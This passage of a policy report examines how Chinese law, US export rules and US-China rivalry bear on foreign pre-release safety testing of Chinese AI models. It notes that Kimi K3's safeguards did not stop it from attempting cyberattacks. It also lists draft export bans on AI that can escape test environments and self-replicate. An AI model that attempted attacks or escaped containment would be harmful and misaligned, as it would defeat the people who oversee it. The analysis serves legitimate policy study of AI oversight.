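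The value of domestic testing depends on how independent the testers are and what they look for. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT's February 2026 benchmark added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and political content, and China Media Project's *China Chatbot 26* describes the Party's definitions of safety as a substantial part of the official tests. A model could pass those tests without anyone asking it about pathogens. If CAICT applies its new benchmark to flagship models before release, much of the apparent gap in testing is due to unpublished results. The gap is real if CAICT does not do this, or if developers can overrule CAICT.

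The remaining disagreement is about whether testing after release is enough. Outsiders can learn a great deal that way. UK AISI, for example, measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as open-weight models. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the weights. Webster suggests that Beijing might accept that risk because the best open Chinese models trail the American ones by roughly six months. Officials may expect Americans to meet new dangers first, leaving China time to block a release. That reasoning works only while the lag lasts, and it applies better to what models can do than to whether a particular model's safeguards hold. An American and British government analysis cited by Webster found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the best American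 models in offensive cyber ability, but that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

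## Whether Chinese law prevents foreign testing

None of the main Chinese laws on data, secrecy, espionage and technology exports mentions AI safety testing. But they restrict things that a tester might need or come across, such as model files, user records and information that officials consider sensitive. A lawyer advising a Chinese developer would want to know who the tester is, what the tester would receive, and whether any of it would leave the country.

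### Data and foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the rule that bears most directly on foreign governments. It forbids companies and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rule between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), and regulators can suspend the company's operations or revoke its licence. They can also fine the managers responsible.

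Article 36 does not naturally apply to a private tester such as METR or Apollo Research. UK AISI and CAISI are government bodies, but neither investigates crimes or enforces regulations. CAISI's status is less clear because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls against Chinese companies. A cautious lawyer might fear that test records given to CAISI would reach the department's export control officials. The law does not define a law enforcement body precisely enough to rule out applying Article 36 to CAISI, so testing by CAISI is risky but not clearly forbidden.

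The European Commission would be a harder case, because it enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand access to a model. On 19 August 2026, China's Justice Ministry ruled that the EU's cross-border inquiries into the retailer JD.com were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. That investigation concerned subsidies and was compulsory, unlike a voluntary safety test, but the ruling gives a Chinese developer a reason to consult officials before answering a European regulator's questions about a model.

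China has separate rules for sending data abroad, which apply whoever receives it. A company needs a security assessment by the cyberspace regulator before it exports "important data", which the regulator defines as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. It also needs an assessment to export the ordinary personal information of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive personal information of more than 10,000. The assessment can take 45 working days after the regulator accepts the application, about three times as long as OpenAI gave its testers for GPT-5.5. Companies that export smaller amounts of personal information can use a standard contract or a certificate instead, and the smallest transfers need neither.

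Most model tests would not need any of this. Rules from March 2024 exempt data from academic cooperation or international trade if it contains no personal information or important data. A tester abroad who sends questions about chemistry and receives answers is probably exempt. A company also need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told it that the data is important or published a description that fits. This helps testers because only some industries have detailed criteria for important data, with car-making furthest ahead, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a Chinese legal guide for exporters.

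An audit is harder, because an auditor who wants to know how people misuse a model needs real conversations, which contain personal information, and may need to inspect the training data. A company can be fined up to 10 million yuan for exporting important data without authorisation, and several times as much for serious breaches of the personal information law. The developer could avoid some of this by letting the auditor read anonymised records in China, but then the rules on secrecy and espionage matter more.

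Cyber tests may also conflict with Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities, which since September 2021 have forbidden anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Most hacking tests use targets that the testers built for the purpose, so the rule rarely matters. But a strong model may find a real flaw in real software during a test, and a foreign tester would see it in the model's answers. The developer would need a way to keep the flaw from the tester, or to report it before the tester saw it.

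### Secrets, espionage and the raids of 2023

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024 and in force since 1 May 2024, covers information that an authorised body has classified through a set procedure. A model that a private company trained on public text is unlikely to contain such information. The law matters more to developers with military or government customers, because they may hold classified material or have tuned a model on official documents. The revision also extended protection to "work secrets", unclassified information that could harm the work of government bodies if it leaked. Supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation is a crime that can bring a life sentence, or the death penalty if the harm is especially serious. The law forbids a foreign test only if it involves secret material, and a developer can usually find that out in advance.

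The Counter-Espionage Law is much less predictable. Its revision, in force since 1 July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to "other documents, data, materials or items" that concern national security and interests. These do not have to be classified, and the law does not list what qualifies. The definition covers a foreign organisation that steals or buys such material and a Chinese one that illegally supplies it. For conduct that falls short of a crime, the authorities can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine an organisation up to 500,000 yuan, or more if it profited. They can also stop a suspect from leaving China, and deport a foreigner and ban them from returning for ten years. Criminal espionage carries at least three years in prison, and courts can impose the death penalty if the harm is especially serious.

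A developer that openly invites a tester is not an obvious target for this law. But a dangerous-capability test is meant to produce findings that concern national security, such as evidence that a model can plan an attack on a power grid. A suspicious official could see giving such evidence to a foreign government institute as supplying national security data to a foreign state. The law doesn't prohibit the test, but it exposes the employee who signs the agreement, and any tester who travels to China, to a small chance of a severe penalty.

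Police actions against foreign consultancies in 2023 made that chance seem larger. In March police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. In April they questioned staff in the Shanghai office of Bain, a management consultancy. In May state television showed raids on several offices of Capvision, which puts clients in touch with industry experts, and state media accused the firm of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. Officials later fined Mintz about 10.7 million yuan for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval, and did not release the five employees until 2025.

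All three actions came before the revised law took effect, so the authorities already had the powers they needed. None of the firms tested AI models. They gathered information about China for clients, often without the knowledge of the companies concerned, so a test that the developer has invited is safer in that respect. An audit is closer to what these firms did, because a foreign visitor interviews engineers about unpublished work and takes the answers home. Capvision's clients did much the same by telephone.

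### Technology exports before October 2026

Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation. Giving away a licence or a technical service can count. The rules ban the export of some technologies, require an export licence for restricted ones, and require companies only to register the contract for the rest.

To export a restricted item, a company must obtain a letter of intent before signing the contract, and then apply for the licence. Under the regulations, officials have 30 working days to decide on the letter and 15 to decide on the licence. An unlicensed export can bring a fine of one to five times the illegal income, which would amount to little for a free safety test, but serious cases can lead to prosecution.

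Until recently it was unclear whether access to a model over the internet counted as an export. *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a legal guide on the website Mondaq, listed remote calls to an algorithm among the activities that might be technology exports, but called it an open question how much cloud access or model sharing would qualify. Companies seldom applied for licences for restricted technology, and there was no public record of the decisions. The AI entries that the ministries added in 2020 covered interactive interfaces and recommendation algorithms. In 2025, a lawyer could have told a developer that a foreign test by API was probably legal, but could not have been certain.

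### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology partly answered the question of whether Chinese law prevents foreign testing. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026) imposed a registration duty from that day and opened a consultation on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports.

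#### The registration duty

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. Companies must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

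The company has to identify itself and the recipient, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the export's value. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the form also covers the technology's secrecy grade and the circumstances of exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim duty of this kind.

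National Law Review (2026), an American legal publication, describes registration as a filing that a company makes before the export and that does not replace any licence the company already needs. MOFCOM expects companies to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets no waiting period and no penalty for failing to register.

ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and overseas licensing, by 22 October, six days after the duty to register began. Its source was a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which had reason to choose reassuring examples. Even so, DeepSeek's experience suggests that a large developer can register a transfer without much delay when officials have no objection.

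#### The draft list

The proposal would ban six AI technologies from export and require a licence for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm. One of the restricted entries covers the core technology of large models: weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use. It applies to a model that meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it
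- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

The computing threshold is the same figure that Illinois uses. ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it and that the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. The parameter threshold covers more models, because Chinese companies short of chips often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for any one answer. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Several more will probably follow, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

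The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft names no ranking body, and a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety. Placing in the top ten of a published safety comparison could therefore bring a model's weights under export control. The test would be hard to apply to a model before release, because no public evaluation of it would exist. An unreleased model would most likely come under the rule because of its size or the computing power used to train it.

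The draft treats unreleased models more strictly than published ones. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. A checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved during training, does not qualify for this exemption until the developer publishes it. National Law Review notes that even the first open release of a large model does not count as "already public", so the developer would have to use the licensing procedure. In its published answers to reporters, MOFCOM does not explain which checkpoints count as "key" or mention unreleased or helpful-only versions.

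#### API access and automatic licences

MOFCOM's answers are clearest about services. The ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Foreign customers who use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website do not receive the technology, so the controls do not apply. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the state broadcaster's account drew the same distinction. Putting the model on servers abroad is an export, but the ministry said it would offer automatic licences where the risk was manageable, such as when a developer uses its own overseas cloud.

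It proposed the same treatment for open-source release, for joint research that uses foreign resources, and for work on international standards. The spokesperson said this would allow export more or less on filing. But Colville notes that China has no procedure yet for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods, which China has used since 2004, usually take ten working days. If technology licences took as long, a developer could still fit one into a release schedule, but the wait would use up most of a two-week testing period unless the company applied early.

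The easier treatment is available only for restricted technologies. The banned technologies include AI-driven technology for writing malicious code that passes certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's summary of the ban includes high success rates at evading defences, escaping from a closed test environment and self-replication. Foreign testers look for the same abilities, so a developer that hired one to check its model for them might learn that it was not allowed to export the model.

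The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on 20 November, called both the list of technologies and the activities that need registration unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treated the catalogue as a proposal. The previous revision took more than six months, from the ministry's draft on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) to the final announcement on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI rules would be ready around the end of April 2027.

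### One model by four routes

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and plans to publish its weights in a month. The company used no classified or "important" data and keeps the model on servers in China. A foreign government institute with no enforcement powers, such as UK AISI, asks to test the model for two weeks before release.

| Route | Under the registration duty now | If the draft becomes final unchanged |
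|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Probably no registration | No licence |
| Helpful-only API | Probably no registration | Probably no licence, unless the ban on malicious-code technology applies |
| Copy of the weights | Registration | Licence, possibly an automatic one |
| Visit to the offices | None if the visitor only tests and reads | Unclear for technical details the visitor learns, but a licence for any weights taken home |

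#### Ordinary API

The institute sends questions and receives answers through an ordinary API, and the weights stay in Beijing. The data-export rules should not apply to questions that a foreigner wrote and answers that contain no personal information. China's filing procedure for AI services applies to services offered to the public in China, not to a private test for a foreign institute.

MOFCOM's exclusion of API services seems to cover this route, but the ministry was answering a question about products that companies sell abroad once the catalogue is final, and didn't address a private test of an unreleased model. Akin considers the scope of the registration duty unsettled, so there is also some doubt about whether it applies to such a test now. The company could reduce that doubt by registering the test voluntarily or asking the ministry.

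The company would also have to check where its API runs. Many companies serve foreign users from servers abroad, and copying the unreleased weights to one of those servers would be an export even if the institute never received them.

Chinese law may deter the institute more than the developer here. The institute's questions would be stored on servers in China, where the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies lawfully request data. An institute that has written detailed questions about nerve agents or pathogens may not want to send them. The EU's code addresses a less serious version of this problem by limiting what developers may do with evaluators' material.

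#### Helpful-only API

A helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests, raises the same questions about location and registration, and a more serious one about content. MOFCOM excluded API access to models in the restricted class but did not address access to banned technology. If the helpful-only version can write and disguise malicious code well enough to meet the draft's thresholds, officials could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The developer could reply that the institute gets only the model's answers, not the technology. That is the more natural reading of the ministry's explanation, but nobody has tested it.

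The Counter-Espionage Law is also a greater concern here, because the developer would be building a version specifically to show a foreign state what attacks it makes possible. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the exclusion for services does not cover controlled technical material that a company supplies alongside them. A Chinese developer would therefore have to check separately whether documents like the monitoring design that OpenAI gave UK AISI were controlled before sending them.

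A helpful-only test limited to biology would be easier to defend than one that included hacking. The draft has no AI entry for biological knowledge, although it bans the export of certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

#### The weights

Sending the institute a copy of the weights is clearly a technology export. The company would keep its intellectual property, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that letting a foreign party run the technology itself is enough to count as an export. The company currently has to register the export, and the draft would require a licence because the model has more than two trillion parameters. Getting a licence through the ordinary procedure could take up to 45 working days, and the company would have published the model by then.

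An automatic licence might solve the problem if the test counted as joint research with foreign resources. The institute would be using its own staff and computers, which fits the wording, but it would be checking the developer's product, not developing anything with the developer. The ministry has not said whether such a test would count.

The draft could therefore make it harder for a company to send a model privately to one institute than to release it publicly, since open release is on the list for automatic licences and safety testing is not. For a smaller model outside the top ten, the company could send the weights after registering the contract, provided that none of the other entries applied. A developer that wanted foreign testing could start with such a model.

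#### A visit to the offices

If the institute's staff test the model in Beijing on the company's computers, no file crosses the border. The technology trade regulations govern transfers from China to abroad, so this testing seems to fall outside them. It is less clear whether the regulations cover technical knowledge that a visitor takes home in notes.

The Export Control Law, a second and stricter regime, covers military and dual-use items. According to Mondaq's guide for exporters, it applies whenever a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign person, even if the item stays in China. Akin points out that the AI list is not part of this regime. But the 2025 revision of the technology catalogue moved dual-use technologies into export control, so a model that officials judged to be dual-use might be subject to both regimes.

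The visit also carries the greatest personal risk, because the visitors would be within reach of the Chinese police and the developer's engineers would be talking to foreign officials about unpublished work. The company could let Chinese officials attend, keep the visitors in a supervised room and forbid notes, which the Illinois law also allows for auditors. That would make the visit safer under Chinese law but the test somewhat less independent.

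### Is the law the main barrier?

The argument that Chinese law prevents foreign testing does not depend on a statute that bans it. Vague laws with severe penalties can deter a company from an activity that is probably legal, especially one that earns it nothing. An employee who approves a foreign test takes the legal risk personally, while most of the benefit goes to the public. The employee loses nothing by refusing. The law also favours Chinese testers, since the rules on foreign authorities and exports did not restrict the access that Z.ai said it gave CAICT.

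The state has also intervened directly in AI. Chinese officials reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, even though Manus had already moved from China to Singapore, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the commerce ministry's July meetings on limiting foreign access to top models, according to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which relayed a Reuters report. The officials also discussed whether leaking core AI technology should be a crime under national security law. A company that attended those meetings would be unlikely to offer a foreign government early access to its next model. Colville argues that even if the licensing system turns out to be convenient, the ministries have given themselves the means to delay or block a release later.

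API testing appears to be lawful, but Chinese developers still don't use it. They already sell foreigners API access to their models, and a foreign institute can buy it on the day of release. An early test would give the institute the same kind of access two weeks sooner. The law, as the ministry explains it, does not distinguish between access before release and access on release day. In October, the officials who met companies in July could have proposed closing off foreign API access, but they proposed the opposite.

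Announcement No. 48 also came too late to explain the lack of foreign testers. The Future of Life Institute's evidence, which shows no foreign tester for any Chinese flagship model, ended four months before the announcement. Only the older laws and the uncertainty about API access can explain that result, and they applied equally to commercial API sales, which went ahead anyway.

Chinese developers accept legal uncertainty when they have something to gain. They publish weights, which gives foreigners far more than any tester would get, and DeepSeek and MiniMax dealt with a new registration requirement within a week. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models through American cloud companies, an arrangement that takes legal work on both sides. Such a company could probably arrange two weeks of API access for a research institute in Singapore or London. The law also doesn't explain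 why DeepSeek and Alibaba name no Chinese tester, since a domestic test avoids most of these difficulties.

The Counter-Espionage Law may deter foreign safety tests even though it has not deterred sales. Unlike a customer who wants the model to write software, a testing institute asks it about weapons and reports to a government, and these differences matter to the security services. There is no public record of a company trying a foreign AI test or being punished for one.

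Chinese law is a good explanation for why no foreign institute receives unreleased weights or audits a Chinese developer in its offices, but a weaker one for the absence of ordinary API tests. Those tests are the safest route under Chinese law but the least useful to a foreign institute, which can learn more from an open-weight model once the developer has published it.

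## How US-China rivalry limits cooperation on testing

A Chinese developer that gives a foreign institute early access to a model has to consider how the institute's government will use the results. The American government has restricted trade with Chinese AI companies, accused several of them of copying American models and warned people against relying on their products. American officials see little reason to show a Chinese tester anything while they believe the United States is ahead. These suspicions would remain even if early testing were clearly legal.

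### CAISI's two jobs

CAISI is probably the American body best placed to test a Chinese model before release, but also the hardest for a Chinese company to trust. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former US AI Safety Institute under this name in June 2025. Its tasks include evaluating the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition in AI. It also looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and represents American interests against foreign rules that would burden American technology. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added checks of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

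Under the same plan, President Trump told CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers, according to NIST, its parent agency. CAISI therefore works with OpenAI as a partner before a release and reports on DeepSeek as a rival afterwards. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025, Lutnick said the findings showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. His remarks don't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but a Chinese company can see from them how American officials might use an early result.

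### What a Chinese company might lose

For a Chinese developer, outside testing carries a bigger risk than bad publicity. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what anyone may supply to it from America. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A test showing that a model is good at planning cyberattacks could count as such a fact. No company appears to have been listed because of a safety test, so this fear is based on what the rule allows.

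Chinese companies already resent these lists. At the July conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as the main complaint. Chinese contacts requested removal from the lists more often than any other gesture of goodwill, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified.

Closer access could also reveal secrets about how a company trained its model. The same collection reports that Chinese laboratories still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they use through partners outside China. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of another company's model, according to Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A tester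 who sees only a model's answers learns little about either matter, but an auditor with the training logs would learn which chips the company used, where they were, and whether an American model had written part of the training data. If the auditor worked for CAISI, those logs would go to the department that enforces the chip controls.

Some Chinese experts still want exchanges on testing. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises the views of Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, who supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods and of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Cai's condition is reciprocity, as China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. That rules out CAISI testing Chinese models while no Chinese body tests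 American ones.

### What American law does to an American tester

The Entity List also constrains testers. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department added Z.ai and several of its subsidiaries to the list, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis. Sending the company anything covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rules cover unpublished software and technical information as well as goods.

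US export controls don't forbid an American to receive something from Z.ai or to use its products. An American evaluator such as METR could therefore probably query an unreleased GLM model by API without a licence, as long as its questions contained no unpublished technical information. Detailed questions about building an exploit might contain such information. The evaluator would also need a licence to send Z.ai test software to run, unless the software was already public.

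Reporting the results to the developer is a harder problem than running the test. An evaluator would normally do this privately, so that the developer can fix the weakness before release, but private technical advice on how to repair a listed company's model could count as a restricted transfer. The evaluator could avoid that by publishing the advice, but this would reveal a working attack before the company had fixed the weakness. A 2022 exception lets Americans share some less sensitive technology with listed companies while developing technical standards, but it would not obviously cover one company's private safety test. Even an unintentional violation can bring a civil penalty, and a small nonprofit may decide that testing Z.ai's models is not worth the legal fees.

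The restriction therefore falls on the Chinese developer that has told outsiders the most about its testing. A British or Singaporean tester would have more freedom, since the list applies to foreigners mainly when they pass on American software or technology.

In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order on Anthropic's models, so a Chinese request for equal access to unreleased American models would be a matter of export policy in Washington too. President Trump has ruled out sharing on broader grounds, saying in September that the United States was far ahead and that a country in the lead doesn't want to share, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, called Chinese models "dangerous" in November and said attackers were using them, according to The Straits Times'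 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Separate institutions

China does not belong to the international body through which government testers compare methods. The United States hosted the first meeting of this body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had no equivalent institute to send to the meeting. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it publishes shared practices for measuring AI systems.

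CnAISDA appeared three months later, in February 2025, to fill that role. Because it is a network, the government did not have to choose one existing institution over the others, as Singer and colleagues explain. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

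These people can represent China in talks with foreign institutes and advise the government at home. But CnAISDA doesn't test models, so it has no results of its own to offer in return. It could introduce a foreign institute to DeepSeek, but it apparently couldn't require DeepSeek to cooperate. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to test models. However, Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand unreleased models from other Chinese developers.

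China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories. They reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Its programme focuses mostly on training people and giving developing countries access to computing power and data. President Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years. Graylin expects WAICO to set technical standards as well and recommends that Western countries take part in its work on evaluation, but it has not announced any testing of frontier models. Some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing.

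Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. A Chinese company could cite the Call to justify inviting an outside tester, but the promise is too loose to give it a reason to.

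### What the 2026 talks agreed

The first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames a mismatch in who attended, with the Americans sending technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese sending diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. Six months later the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

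Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart the dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this in general terms but gave no agenda, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China is an awkward partner for this because its leading developers publish their models' weights.

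The first session took place in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry placing it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". This arrangement gave the talks regular meetings and senior leaders, but it also put AI safety beside tariffs and export controls, where either side can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Carnegie argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" bargain, in which it eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Other experts think the safety talks require looser controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

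#### The incident channel

Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's report from the New York meeting, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same.

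A recent mistake had shown why such a channel might be useful. CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot's output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. Wang suggests that CNN's story prompted the agreement, which followed within about a week, but neither government has linked the two.

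The governments have not defined an incident or said which agencies will use the channel. Wang adds that they have not agreed on who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security, and that China insists on equal terms. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, understood that the channel was already running, according to China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). But in mid-November The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still described the hotline as an idea that the presidents would try to advance.

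Such alerts concern models that have already done something wrong, and they don't give anyone access to a model. They could still make testing easier later, because the two sides would need shared terms for what a model did and how serious it was.

#### Testing on the agenda

On 10 November Bessent said that the United States expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest sign that pre-deployment testing has entered the talks, but Bessent was describing an exchange of methods, which would not require either government to let the other test any models.

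Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a positive thing. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported.

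The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published an account of the session by early December. Three days before the session, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, urged the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system, which implies that they had not yet discussed this.

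The Americans may soon have more to exchange, since the White House said on 3 December that the six companies in its AI accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Whether the talks lead to joint work also depends on the officials below the two presidents. Asia Society warns that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next steps.

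### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

The two governments have settled a similar dispute before, over company accounts. Since 2002, any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States has had to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created after the Enron fraud. Its inspectors read auditors' working papers to see whether they checked the accounts. For more than a decade, China refused to allow inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrecy and sovereignty. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents in enforcement cases did not solve the problem.

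In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, turned out to have invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, were at risk of a ban.

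China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. By the PCAOB's account, it had four main terms:

- The inspectors alone choose which firms and audits to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- They see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out.
- They can keep the information they need, though they may only view certain sensitive material, such as personal data.
- They can interview anyone involved in the audits.

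The Chinese regulator gave a different account of the deal, in which the Americans would receive the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both governments could accept the difference because the PCAOB would judge the agreement by what its inspectors saw.

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting the mainland affiliate of KPMG and the Hong Kong affiliate of PwC. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had gained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. China did not end the inspections over those results, and the PCAOB's finding of full access still stood in 2025. If China obstructs it again, the PCAOB can withdraw that finding, which would revive the threat of the trading ban.

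An AI testing agreement could copy the deal's location and the inspectors' freedom to choose their targets, but probably not the pressure that produced it. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and Congress could cut off their access to them. DeepSeek has no listed shares, and Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. The nearest equivalent would be to bar untested models from American cloud services, but American companies can download open weights and run them without the developer's help, so much of the burden would fall on those American companies. Restricting chip sales would also put less pressure on China than it might appear to. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence.

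The material to be inspected is also different. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-controlled companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, which put some of the most sensitive files out of the inspectors' reach. A developer can't similarly remove the dangerous part of a model before a test for dangerous abilities. Accounting also has settled standards for a good audit, and inspectors review audits of past years. AI testers still disagree about methods and would have a few weeks to work before a release. China did not ask to inspect American accounting firms in return, but it wants reciprocity on AI.

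Opening the files also did not protect the companies from other American measures. In May 2025 two Republican lawmakers, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott, asked the stock market regulator to delist Alibaba and 24 other Chinese companies on national security grounds, even though inspectors had the access that Congress had demanded. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that passing a safety test would not protect it from such measures.

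### Three possible arrangements

#### A tester from a third country

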